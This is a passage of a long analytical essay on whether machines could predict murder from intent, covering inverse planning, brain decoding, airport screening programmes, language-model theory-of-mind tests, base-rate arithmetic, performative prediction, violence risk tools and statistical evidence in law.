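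Suppose instead that Cole aims, thinks of Marsh's children, lowers the rifle and drives home. Under the Model Penal Code, he has a defence to attempted murder if he has really given up the plan. In England he is guilty of attempted murder, though his change of mind may reduce his sentence. Alexander and Ferzan would say that he never became culpable for an attempt. If a machine had knocked him down as he raised the rifle, it would have used force on a man who was going to change his mind anyway.

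## Can a machine tell what a person intends?

The story of Cole stated what he intended. A machine watching a real Cole on that Friday would have to infer his intention from a parked car, a man who did not get out of it, and perhaps a record of a rifle sale. People make such inferences about one another all day without much effort, and psychologists have tried to describe how. Other researchers have tried measuring the brain or nerves instead of behaviour.

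### Working backwards from behaviour

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns, and runs the other way. An onlooker might suppose that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is rushing to her next errand. In both cases, the onlooker assumes that she is acting sensibly to get something she wants.

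Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning reverses this, in three steps:

1. List the goals the person might have, and give each a probability before watching (the prior).
2. For each goal, work out how likely someone pursuing it would be to act as this person did (the likelihood).
3. Multiply the two figures for each goal, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one.

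This is Bayes' rule, and in symbols it reads:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The second step needs a theory of how people act. Baker and colleagues assume that people take roughly the route that gets them what they want with the least effort, with some random variation. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where an action's value is higher the less effort it will take to reach the goal that way. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. A single detour is strong evidence that the person is heading somewhere else if β is high, but weak evidence if β is low.

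In a test of the method, 16 people watched short animations of a circle, described as an alien, moving across a grid with a wall and three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the wall had a gap but the circle went round the wall anyway, viewers rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, since anyone heading for B would have gone through the gap. If the circle then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds. A model that allowed goals to change along the way matched the average ratings with a correlation of 0.97, against 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been heading for at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model.

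These figures measure agreement with human viewers, not accuracy. The circles had no goals, so there was no correct answer to compare the viewers' judgements with. A machine that matched people's judgements perfectly would also repeat their mistakes. In the first experiment, a crude rule that the circle is heading for whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96. Inverse planning did clearly better only where the earlier path mattered. A careful killer's last few steps look like anyone else's, so those are probably the cases that matter most for preventing murder.

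Killing also differs from reaching a square on a grid because the goal concerns another person. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to agents with goals about each other, such as helping or hindering someone trying to climb a hill or open a box. This shows that the method can handle goals other than destinations, though hindering someone is still very different from murder.

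### A man with a hammer

Suppose a man carries a hammer to his ex-partner's house. He takes a roundabout route, and his phone is off. The machine considers three goals, with invented but not absurd numbers:

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of this behaviour | Prior × likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill her | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00050 | 3.2% |
| Return a borrowed tool | 0.499 | 0.02 | 0.00998 | 64.5% |
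| Do a repair | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00500 | 32.3% |

A man who means to kill her is 25 times as likely to behave this way as one who is returning a tool, and 50 times as likely as one who has come to do a repair. This behaviour raises the probability of killing about thirtyfold, but the man is still almost certainly harmless.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the machine starts with a probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and reduces the other two probabilities to fit, the same walk with the same hammer gives 25 per cent. Starting from 1 in 10 gives 79 per cent. A higher prior might be justified because he threatened her last week, which is at least a fact about him. But a machine could also raise the prior because of how often other men in his situation have killed. This base rate largely determines how many harmless people such a machine would accuse.

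The likelihoods are no easier to estimate. A flat battery can explain both a phone that is off and an odd route, because a man without a map on his phone may well get lost. A programmer who overlooked this might take the one in ten innocent visitors whose phones are off and the one in ten who take an odd route, multiply the two, and conclude that one in a hundred does both. If the true figure were one in ten, the probability of killing would be about 0.5 per cent instead of 3.

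The list of goals can also be wrong. The man might want to smash her windows, for example. If that goal is on the list with a prior of 0.01, taken from the repair, and a likelihood of 0.5, its probability comes out at about 25 per cent, and that of killing at 2.5 per cent. If it is missing, murder is the only sinister goal left to explain the evidence. The error in this example is small, because most of the missing goal's probability goes to the innocent explanations. It would be much larger if the man had sent a message that ruled those explanations out.

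The machine also assumes that people act efficiently. If a man carrying a hammer takes a roundabout route, the machine counts it against him, because the route is a poor way to return a hammer but a good way to arrive unseen. He may only have stopped for petrol. One of Baker and colleagues' models allows for stops along the way, but a machine using it would have to decide how readily to assume one. Greco, Sheckley's hired gunman, plans his movements, so they would give the machine plenty of evidence. Dinelli, the panicking robber, does not act efficiently. For people like him β is low, and their behaviour reveals little about their goals until very late. Sheckley's brain-wave detector had the opposite weakness, as it was worse at detecting killers like Greco than people like Dinelli.

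### What would the machine be looking for?

The hammer calculation doesn't define what it means to have the goal "kill her". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define it with a counterfactual test, under which an agent intends an outcome if he would act differently were that outcome certain to happen anyway. Cole would presumably drive home if he learned that Marsh was about to die of other causes, so by this test he intends Marsh's death.

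The formal version assumes that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the best result on average by their own standards. Take the action a that the person chose. Hold an outcome O at whatever value a would have given it, and ask whether some alternative a′ is now at least as good:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O held as a would have made it)

If so, a was worth doing because it affected O. A further condition is that the intended result is the value of O the person most prefers among those they think possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung affects whether the patient lives or dies, but intends only that the patient lives.

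Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the test with Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, an obstacle to his inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if it made no difference to Rufus, but he would plant it whether or not it affected Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus and not Sibella. The simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant the bomb if either death were taken away, so he seems to intend neither. The full definition handles this case by testing sets of outcomes. Louis intends the outcomes in the smallest set that, once settled, leaves him no reason to act.

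In the first version, though, Louis knows that Sibella will be sitting beside the bomb. English law would let a jury find that he intended her death, as with the insurance bomber on the aeroplane, but Ashton points out that definitions of this type always count side effects as unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately, by how much more likely the action made the outcome than some alternative would have. They reduce the blame if the alternative would have required a great sacrifice from the agent. By that measure Louis is to blame for Sibella's death, so the theory as a whole does not excuse him, but a machine that checked only for intention would.

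The result also depends on how an engineer defines the outcomes in the model. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, an agent diverts a runaway trolley into a man whose body stops it before it reaches five others. The agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model lists the collision and the death as separate events, but intends the death if the model lists them as one. Suppose also that Cole wants to kill Marsh with his own hands, and would shoot him even if Marsh were about to die anyway. Under the test, Cole does not intend the death unless the engineer lists "Marsh dies by Cole's hand" as an outcome.

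Ashton builds his definitions from the law instead. A person directly intends a result if they could have acted otherwise, were able to observe or infer the result, foresaw that their action could cause it, and aimed at it. They also intend any steps the result requires. They *obliquely* intend side effects that they think are almost certain to follow, either from the action itself or from its success. This covers Sibella, and also passengers on a plane with an unreliable bomb, who will probably survive but will almost certainly die if the plan works.

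An intended result need not be likely. Ashton borrows the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but still intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less comfortable calling this intent, and say "hopes" is often the better word for a long shot, as when someone buys a lottery ticket. For murder, the law seems right to count the long shot as intended, since otherwise people who expected to miss could shoot at others with impunity.

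One part of Ashton's definition is much too broad. It allows a machine to infer that someone aimed at a result because they could have done something less likely to cause it. Every elective operation carries a small risk of death that the surgeon could avoid by cancelling, so the clause implies that the surgeon intends to kill. Ashton defends the clause by saying that courts reason this way when a man fires a loaded gun at somebody's head. He recognizes the difficulty and notes that a very cautious self-driving car might never leave the garage. But the gunman example is convincing because a shot at the head is very likely to kill and has few other purposes, and the clause requires neither condition.

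Ashton defines *ulterior* intent for plans like Cole's on Monday. The person foresees a situation in which they would act with intent to bring about the result, and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. This definition depends almost entirely on the word "committed", and Ashton does not say how to recognise a commitment in a person. He was writing about software, and if a program has stopped learning, an inspector can in principle read what it will do in each situation. Ashton suggests that such a program might count as attempting a crime as soon as somebody switches it on. He calls this pre-crime and expects it to cause problems. Nobody can inspect Cole in that way, partly because he can still change what he will do.

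Neither definition specifies how a machine should get its evidence. The counterfactual test depends on what Cole would do if Marsh were already dying. Unless somebody arranges that situation, the machine has to infer what Cole would do from what he has done so far.

### Reading an intention from the brain

The nearest real equivalent to Sheckley's first detector is a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity and, like that detector, is too big to move. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight people with one. On each trial, a participant privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers that had not yet appeared. After a delay of between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds, the numbers appeared, followed by four possible answers, and the participant's choice showed whether they had added or subtracted.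 The answers appeared in random positions so that nobody could prepare a finger movement in advance. Earlier experiments may have detected that kind of preparation rather than the decision behind it.

The researchers trained a program on some of the scans and tested it on the rest. Using the best region, near the front of the brain in the middle, the program identified the intention during the delay 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Overall activity there was the same for both intentions, so the program must have used the fine pattern of activity. Once the participants began calculating, the program could no longer identify the intention from this region, but it could from another one further back.

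This was a real discovery about the brain, but 71 per cent is the result from the best of the regions searched, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. The program also had to choose between only two options, and it had examples of both from people who cooperated. A similar program for detecting an intent to murder would need many scans of someone intending to kill, and scans of the same person intending something else. Haynes told Live Science, in *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, that the work could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers must first observe people having the different kinds of thought. According to Psychiatric News, his later experiments found brain activity that predicted a decision up to seven seconds before the person acted. Those decisions, too, were between adding and subtracting or between two buttons, and had no emotional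 content.

Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) studied a distinction that juries face in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*. A smuggler who knows there are drugs in his suitcase may deserve a heavier sentence than one who only suspects it and carries the case anyway. Gideon Yaffe, whose account of attempts would permit punishment so early, was one of the researchers. According to New Atlas, 40 people lay in a scanner and decided whether to carry a suitcase across an imaginary border, given a stated chance of a search. There were between one and five suitcases, one of which held contraband, so participants knew what they would be carrying when there was only one suitcase and were taking a risk when there were more.

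Vilares and colleagues report that a machine-learning program could identify each participant's state from the scans with high accuracy. They add that people struggle to sort defendants into these categories even with the legal definitions in front of them, so a tool that helped would be welcome. But the experimenters created the two states by varying the number of suitcases, so the program may have detected the difference between certainty and uncertainty, which also arises in poker, rather than anything specific to guilt. Even a perfect test for knowledge would not show what a person intends. The British Neuroscience Association noted that the team wanted to replicate the result before drawing strong conclusions.

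Researchers have since used brain scans to decode much richer thoughts. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained a decoder on about 16 hours of scans from each of three people listening to stories. It recovered the rough gist of stories those people heard or silently imagined. It worked badly on anyone it had not been trained on, and participants could disrupt it by, for example, silently naming animals. In 2025 Tang and Huth cut the training for a new person to about an hour, and that may fall further. The method still requires someone to lie in a scanner and cooperate, which would-be murderers have little reason to do. The gist of a thought also doesn't establish what a person intends, since "I'll kill him" could be a vow, a line from a film, or a moment of anger.

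### Nervous travellers

The US Department of Homeland Security tried to detect intent without the scanner. From about 2007 it developed Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), which used remote sensors to measure signals such as heart rate, breathing and eye movements in people passing through a checkpoint, and looked for signs of "malintent". By 2011 the department claimed about 70 per cent accuracy in the laboratory and had begun testing the system outside it.

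That figure sounds similar to the one for Haynes's sums, but it is harder to interpret. Real attackers are too rare to turn up in a trial, so researchers instruct volunteers to play them. A volunteer told to sneak a fake device past a checkpoint intends to follow instructions, and may be excited about it. A real attacker might be as calm as Greco, while plenty of harmless travellers have racing hearts because they are late for a flight.

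The Transportation Security Administration, which screens American air passengers, trained officers for a similar purpose. Its SPOT programme taught them to pick out passengers whose behaviour suggested stress, fear or deception. *Aviation Security* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People who judged deception from behaviour did no better than chance, or only slightly better. In the best-known meta-analysis of this kind, by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo in 2006, they were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

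Homeland Security published a validation study of SPOT in April 2011, but GAO found that problems with the study's methods limited its usefulness. GAO also found that officers referred passengers for further screening at different rates, which raised doubts about the indicators. If some officers see suspicious behaviour far more often than their colleagues do, the difference may well lie in the officers. GAO recommended that the agency limit future funding.

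Most of the 400 studies concerned lying, and a hostile passenger can stand in a queue without telling any lies, so the studies don't prove that hostile intent is impossible to detect from behaviour. They do show that human observers mostly fail at a closely related task, which researchers have studied for decades under much easier conditions. A machine might detect signs that people miss, but someone would have to demonstrate that with people who really meant harm.

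### Language models as judges of intention

The airport work is over a decade old, and a machine built today would probably use a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to interpret what people write and do. Such models have an advantage over the hammer calculation because nobody has to list the goals in advance. Their training text already covers situations such as smashed windows and flat batteries.

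*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared language models with about 1,900 people on the same psychological tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 did at least as well as the people at recognising indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact, because it was too cautious to say whether the speaker had known. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it usually chose correctly. A machine built to prevent murder would constantly face the same choice between committing to a judgement and withholding one. Its designers would have to decide how sure it must be before it accuses anyone, because no fact about the suspect determines that threshold.

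Models were also better at inferring a person's state of mind than at using it to predict what the person would do. In one story from *SimpleToM*, by Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024), a shopper takes a tube of crisps to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. Most models correctly answered that she did not know about the mould. They did much worse when asked whether she would pay or complain, often predicting that she would report mould she could not have seen. In a murder case, a model making the same error would correctly infer what a man believes but mispredict what he will do.

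Video was harder still. In *MMToM-QA* (2024), Chuanyang Jin and colleagues asked two-choice questions about the beliefs and goals of a person searching for things in an apartment. People scored 93 per cent. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 44 per cent, no better than chance. A system that combined a smaller language model with inverse planning scored about 77 per cent. The following year *AutoToM*, by Zhining Zhang and colleagues, used a language model to propose possible goals and estimate the probabilities, then applied Bayes' rule to them. It reported better results than earlier methods on several such tests.

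The models in the 2024 studies are several generations old, and newer ones very likely score higher, so 44 per cent should not be taken as a limit. But however high the scores rise, every one of these tests has an answer key only because somebody wrote the story or programmed the character, and so decided what was in its mind. There is no answer key for a real man standing outside a house with a hammer. A model could score 100 per cent on invented people and still give us little reason to trust it on real people who are hiding something, particularly if it had to tell plans from fiction in what they typed. A probability from a language model is no better founded than the one a programmer made up for the hammer example, unless someone has checked it against what people went on to do.

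### What an accurate reading would leave open

Even if a machine overcame these problems and read intentions correctly, its reading would still not show how firmly the person held them. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing what people intended to do, and found that a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Most of the experiments concerned ordinary matters like exercise, where people fail through laziness or forgetfulness. The gap may be wider for murder, because killing someone is usually harder and most people have much stronger reasons to stop. But it could be narrower among people who have already bought a gun. Researchers can't ethically run experiments to settle this.

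Resolve also changes with circumstances the person has not yet faced. A machine that read Cole's mind perfectly on Monday would measure his determination accurately, but it could not detect what might make him lower the rifle on Friday if he had never imagined it.

People can be wrong about themselves, too. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most of the time the volunteers did not notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made. People presumably know more about a decision to kill a business partner than about a choice between two faces. But the man with the hammer might sincerely believe that he only wants to talk, and that he has brought the hammer in case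 her new boyfriend is there. A machine that read his mind as he walked up the path would then detect no intention to kill, even if he killed her twenty minutes later.

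## How many harmless people would it accuse?

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and built a machine that judged 99 people in every 100 correctly, far better than Haynes's scanner or the airport officers. If a government used it on a whole country, nearly everyone it accused would still be harmless, because very few people are going to kill anyone.

Showing why takes four quantities:

- The **base rate** is how common the predicted event is in the whole group being judged.
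- **Sensitivity** is the share of future killers whom the machine flags.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags.
- **Predictive value** is the share of flagged people who would in fact have killed.

"Harmless" here means only that the person would not have killed anybody in the period. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent means that the machine would accuse 1 per cent of harmless people, not that 1 per cent of its accusations would be wrong. There are tens of millions of harmless people, so it would wrongly accuse hundreds of thousands.

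### One year in England and Wales

Take a country with 48 million adults, 500 of whom will kill someone in the next year. A machine with 99 per cent sensitivity flags 495 of the killers. With a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it also flags about 480,000 other people. So about one flag in 970 is right. In general:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

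For half the flags to be right, the machine could flag no more than 495 harmless people out of almost 48 million, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 97,000.

The real figures are close to these. Police in England and Wales recorded 499 homicides in the year to March 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) bulletin *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). About 51 million people there were aged 16 or over in mid-2025, based on the age breakdown in the ONS's *Population estimates for England and Wales* (2026). If each homicide had one killer, the machine would flag 494 killers and about 510,000 other people, so about one flag in 1,030 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 103,000.

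The number of killers can differ from the number of homicides. In the year to March 2025, police initially recorded 524 deaths as homicides. ONS counted 527 suspects charged over them by that December, with nobody yet charged in 26 per cent of cases. If those cases involved as many people per case as the others, there may have been about 700 killers, and one flag in about 740 would be right. But homicide includes manslaughter, which people can commit without intending serious harm. Padgett, reporting for the broadcaster LBC, gave 444 murders and 68 manslaughters among the 518 homicides in the year to June 2025. A machine that looked only for murderous intent would therefore have fewer people to find among the same 51 million. Neither correction makes much difference, because the machine would still falsely accuse half a million people.

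Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. A machine that never flagged anyone would be right about more than 99.99 per cent of people but would prevent no deaths. Homeland Security claimed 70 per cent accuracy for its airport sensors. If that meant 70 per cent sensitivity and a 30 per cent false-positive rate, the sensors would flag about 15 million harmless people in England and Wales, and only one flag in roughly 44,000 would be right. Sudhakar and Singh (2018) objected in *Ethical Questions in NLP Research*, a paper on machine analysis of language, that even an error of one percentage point is too large to brush aside when a technology is used worldwide. An error of that size would be too large for predicting murder even if the technology were used in only one country.

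The calculation also assumes that the machine judges each person once a year, whereas a watchbird patrols constantly. If the machine judged everyone once a day with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 97 per cent of harmless people at least once over a year. Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, because the same angry or eccentric people would keep setting it off, so it would accuse fewer people but accuse some of them every week.

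### Searching a smaller group

One remedy is to examine only people who have given some cause for concern. The same machine's flags are right 9 per cent of the time in a group where one person in 1,000 is going to kill, 50 per cent where one in 100 is, and 92 per cent where one in ten is.

But most killers may be outside the group. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50,000 people have recently threatened to kill somebody and 100 of them will do it. The machine flags 99 of those killers and 499 other people, so about one flag in six is right, a large improvement. But it also misses the 399 killers who never threatened anyone, so it finds only about 20 per cent of all killers.

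Somebody also has to choose which group's base rate to use, and a person belongs to many groups. Cole is a man, a rifle owner and someone who has fallen out with a business partner, and each group has a different base rate. No fact about Cole makes one of them the right group to use. Tools built on different groups and different questions can therefore disagree about the same person. In *Forks Over Knives*, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) describe an Iowa case, *State v. Gordon*, in which one tool rated the defendant a high risk for committing another sexual offence and another rated him an average risk. They call this "predictive inconsistency" and trace it to defensible design choices, such as which data to collect and which method to fit. They do not expect anyone to eliminate it. They propose that designers document the reasonable alternatives and show how much a person's score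 varies between them. A judge could then see that Gordon's rating depended partly on which tool someone had picked.

### Waiting for stronger evidence

A machine that waits until someone aims a gun is right much more often than one that acts earlier. Suppose cameras record 300 people aiming a gun at someone, and 100 of them mean to fire. Some further sign, perhaps a tightening finger, appears in 80 of those 100 and in 8 of the other 200, so it is 20 times as likely in people who mean to fire (80 per cent against 4 per cent). A machine that acts on the sign stops 88 people and is right about 80 of them, or 91 per cent.

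Odds give the same result more quickly. A chance of one in three is odds of 1 to 2, and multiplying by 20 gives 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. For a random adult in England and Wales, evidence of the same strength would raise the chance of a killing only to about 1 in 5,000.

The eight mistakes are less troubling than the half million in the national search, because a man who aims a gun at somebody without meaning to fire has usually already done something seriously wrong, while most of the half million would have done nothing wrong.

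But 20 of the people who mean to fire never show the sign, so a machine that waits for it does nothing about them until they shoot. If it acted as soon as it detected the aim, it would stop all 100 people who mean to fire, but also 200 who do not. At a given quality of evidence, a designer cannot both require more certainty and save more victims.

Suppose the odds that Cole will kill start the week at 1 to 100,000, and the machine detects each step as he takes it. The multipliers for each step are guesses.

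| What the machine detects | Times likelier if he will kill | Odds afterwards | Probability | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He buys a rifle | 50 | 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% | Three days |
| He sits in his car outside Marsh's house | 200 | 1 to 10 | 9% | Up to two hours |
| He aims at Marsh | 100 | 10 to 1 | 91% | About a second |

The evidence hardly justifies knocking on Cole's door while there is still time to talk to him, and by the time he is more likely than not to kill, only force will stop him. Different guesses would change the figures, but the general pattern seems hard to avoid when a killer keeps his plans to himself.

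Better evidence could help. If the machine had read Cole's written plan on Monday, and people who will kill are 20,000 times as likely as others to write one, the odds that he would kill would rise to 1 to 5 with four days left. But the machine would have to read private notes, and it would also flag some harmless people, such as novelists plotting a fictional murder.

Speed also helps. A watchbird that can strike within a second can wait until an attacker takes aim, so it needs much less foresight than a slow one. I think this is the best thing about Sheckley's design, but his engineers lose it when they add learning circuits to search for ever more remote signs of murder.

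Many killings offer no early evidence. The ONS attributes about 51 per cent of homicides in the year to March 2025 to a quarrel, a revenge attack or a loss of temper. A revenge attack may take weeks to plan, but someone who loses his temper may have had no intention to kill five minutes earlier. The most common sharp weapon was a kitchen knife, used in 95 of the killings, so there would often have been no weapon purchase for a machine to detect. Even a machine that read intentions perfectly in January would find no intention to kill in a man who will stab his brother in an argument in June, so it could flag him only by predicting an intention he has not yet formed.

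### Checking predictions that people act on

Anyone can check a rain forecast the next day, but if someone acts to prevent a predicted murder and none happens, the outcome doesn't show whether the prediction was right. There would also have been no murder if the prediction was wrong. Whoever records the case of Dinelli, the robber whom the watchbird shocked in mid-sentence, could therefore count it as a success or a mistake.

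Suppose a machine flags 1,000 people, of whom 300 would have killed. The police visit all 1,000 and prevent nine in ten of the killings, so 30 people die. The machine was right 30 per cent of the time, but an auditor who compares flags with deaths will conclude that it was right only 3 per cent of the time. A police chief who looks at the same data and treats every flagged person who didn't kill as a prevented murder will claim 100 per cent.

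If engineers then retrain the machine on those outcomes, it will learn that people like these are fairly safe. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a similar problem in medicine. A program trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because doctors had recognised the danger and sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of its most vulnerable patients.

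Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem *performative prediction*. Normally, a model is trained and tested on data from a fixed source. When people act on its predictions, the data depend on the model. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining tends to settle on such a model if outcomes respond only mildly to the predictions. In the murder example, outcomes respond strongly, so the machine might flag a group, stop flagging them after retraining on data in which they stayed harmless, and start again after the next killings.

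A stable model can still be a bad one. If employers dismissed everyone the machine flagged, and some of those people became violent after losing their jobs and homes, its predictions would be accurate partly because the dismissals had led to violence.

Researchers can still measure accuracy, but only if some people's outcomes do not depend on the machine. They could run the machine, seal its predictions so that nobody acts on them, and later compare them with what happened. If the list of predicted killers were perfect, about 500 people would die that year while their killers' names stayed sealed. Keeping the list sealed would be easier to defend if only one name in 1,030 were right, so the better a machine seems to be, the harder it is to justify testing it this way.

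A more humane version uses old records. Researchers give the machine only what was known on some past date and check its predictions against the killings that followed. This doesn't require letting anyone die, but police and doctors will already have intervened with some of the people who looked most dangerous, and the world may have changed since.

Researchers could also act on a random selection of the flags. What happened to the people left alone would show how often the machine was right, and comparing the two groups would show whether intervening helped. This could be fair when a programme has fewer places than candidates and assigns them by lottery. It would be indefensible to use a lottery to decide whether to stop someone seen aiming a gun. Researchers could instead compare people who scored just above the threshold with people just below it. This avoids withholding help at random,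 but the result applies only to people near the threshold.

Occasionally a court ruling lets researchers test predictions of dangerousness. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had wrongly held a man in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. The state then moved 967 patients to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, having until then treated them as too dangerous for such places. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for about four years and found that fewer than 3 per cent went back to a secure hospital for dangerous behaviour. Many were middle-aged or older by then, and most began the period under hospital supervision, so the study doesn't show what they would have done if the state had simply released them. But it does suggest that the official view of these patients went unchallenged for years because the state never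 let anyone test it.

Comparing the number of murders before and after a machine's introduction is the weakest test of whether it works, though probably the one a government would advertise. Homicide incidents in England and Wales fell from 549 to 508 in the year to March 2025, and the ONS found the change was not statistically significant. Preventing 41 killings in its first year would be a great achievement for a machine, but nobody could tell from the annual totals alone whether the machine or chance had caused the fall.

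### What arrest records measure

Because homicide is rare, researchers usually test their tools on violence in general, which they often measure by arrests or convictions. The Office for National Statistics warns that police records are better indicators of police activity than of crime trends. It estimates that only about 36 per cent of the crimes covered by its main survey, excluding fraud and computer misuse, reach the police.

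Suppose 10 per cent of flagged people and 10 per cent of everyone else commit an assault, so the flags are worthless. If the police watch the flagged people more closely and catch 60 per cent of the offenders among them, but only 20 per cent of the others, then 6 per cent of flagged people will be arrested, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Flagged people will seem three times as dangerous as everyone else. If engineers train the next version of the machine on those arrests, it will learn to flag the people the police were already watching.

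Arrest records also err in the other direction, by missing violent people. A man who beats his wife for years without anyone reporting it appears in the data as harmless, so a tool that correctly flagged him will be marked wrong. Homicide records are much better, since most bodies are found and the police investigate the deaths. But a killer who is never identified still counts as harmless.

### What violence risk tools have achieved

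For decades, psychiatrists, prisons and courts have used formal tools to estimate the risk of violence. Most are checklists or statistical formulas based on things like age, previous offences and drug use. Greene and colleagues put the number in use worldwide at over 200.

Seena Fazel and colleagues published the best-known pooled study of risk assessment tools in the *BMJ* in 2012. It covered 73 samples and 24,827 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients, about 24 per cent of whom offended during follow-up periods that averaged about four years. The main analysis counted people as flagged if they were rated moderate or high risk. Tools designed to predict violence typically flagged 92 per cent of the people who went on to be violent and 64 per cent of those who did not. Of the people flagged, 41 per cent were later violent, compared with 9 per cent of those rated low risk.

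The tools were fairly good at identifying people who were unlikely to be violent, which can help in deciding whom to release, but poor at identifying those who would be violent. But violence was common in the groups studied, and it includes far more than homicide. A tool with the same false-positive rate, applied to everyone over 16 in England and Wales, would flag about 33 million harmless people.

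Pistone (2012), in a critical review of the study's methods, suggested that psychologists could predict violence better by considering personality traits alongside other assessments. Perhaps they could, but a false-positive rate of 64 per cent would have to fall more than 60,000-fold before half of the flags in a national search for killers were right, and I see no reason to expect a personality test to achieve that.

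The tools in the 2012 study are old, so it is better read as history than as a limit on what prediction can do. But later reviews are not much more encouraging. In 2022 Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of tools used at sentencing. Most of the studies reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The larger independent studies reported figures from 0.57 to 0.75. Tools tended to do better when their developers helped to write the study. Most studies did not report rates of false positives, which is a serious omission because the area under the curve measures how well a tool ranks people, not how many harmless people it would flag. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and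 colleagues, 2023) reviewed tools that secure hospitals use routinely and noted continuing uncertainty about the extent and quality of the evidence for them.

### Would a high probability be enough for a verdict?

Even if these problems were solved too, and a machine's flags were right 96 per cent of the time, a court might refuse to convict anyone because of a flag. A well-known puzzle about evidence suggests it would have a good reason.

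The legal scholar Charles Nesson described this hypothetical case in 1979. Twenty-five prisoners in identical clothes are in a yard with a guard. A witness too far away to tell them apart sees one prisoner walk away and hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The prosecution charges one of the 25. The probability that he took part is 96 per cent, and there is no other evidence. Most people think the court should acquit him. Yet they would probably accept a conviction based on a witness who recognised his face, even if such witnesses are wrong more than 4 per cent of the time.

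In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the 96 per cent figure lacks the right causal connection to this prisoner. If a witness recognised him attacking the guard, his attack helped to cause the testimony. But his actions affected the number of attackers only if he was one of them, which is the point in dispute.

A killing on Friday can't cause evidence on Monday, so a prediction can't meet this requirement in the simplest way, but it might meet it if the evidence and the killing have a common cause. Cole's intention leads him to write the plan on Monday, and will lead him to shoot on Friday if it lasts. The plan therefore seems to be individual evidence against him, but the rate at which men like Cole kill their business partners doesn't seem to be. Greene and colleagues quote the criminologist Richard Berk and the statistician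 Justin Bleich, who would let a tool use shoe size if it helped to predict reoffending, and who write, "Why shoe size matters is immaterial." For Thomson, whether shoe size counted as individual evidence would depend on why it predicted reoffending.

A critic can reply that a causal connection is valuable only because it usually makes evidence more reliable. If the statistics are more reliable than the witness, it is not obvious why a court should prefer the witness.

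In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different explanation, based on whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant had been innocent. (They call this sensitivity, which is unrelated to the share of killers that a machine flags.) If the recognised prisoner had been hiding in the shed, the witness probably would not have named him, but the 96 per cent would have been the same whichever prisoner had hidden. Part of the machine's case against the man with the hammer has this weakness, because the base rate for men in his situation would be no lower if he had come to return the hammer.

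The three authors argue that courts should care about this property because of incentives, not for its own sake. A prisoner who knows that the court will convict all 25 has less reason to go to the shed. Similarly, a machine that accused people because of their age and neighbourhood would give them no reason to behave well, since nothing they did would affect the accusation. One that relied on threats and weapons would at least give them a reason not to make threats.

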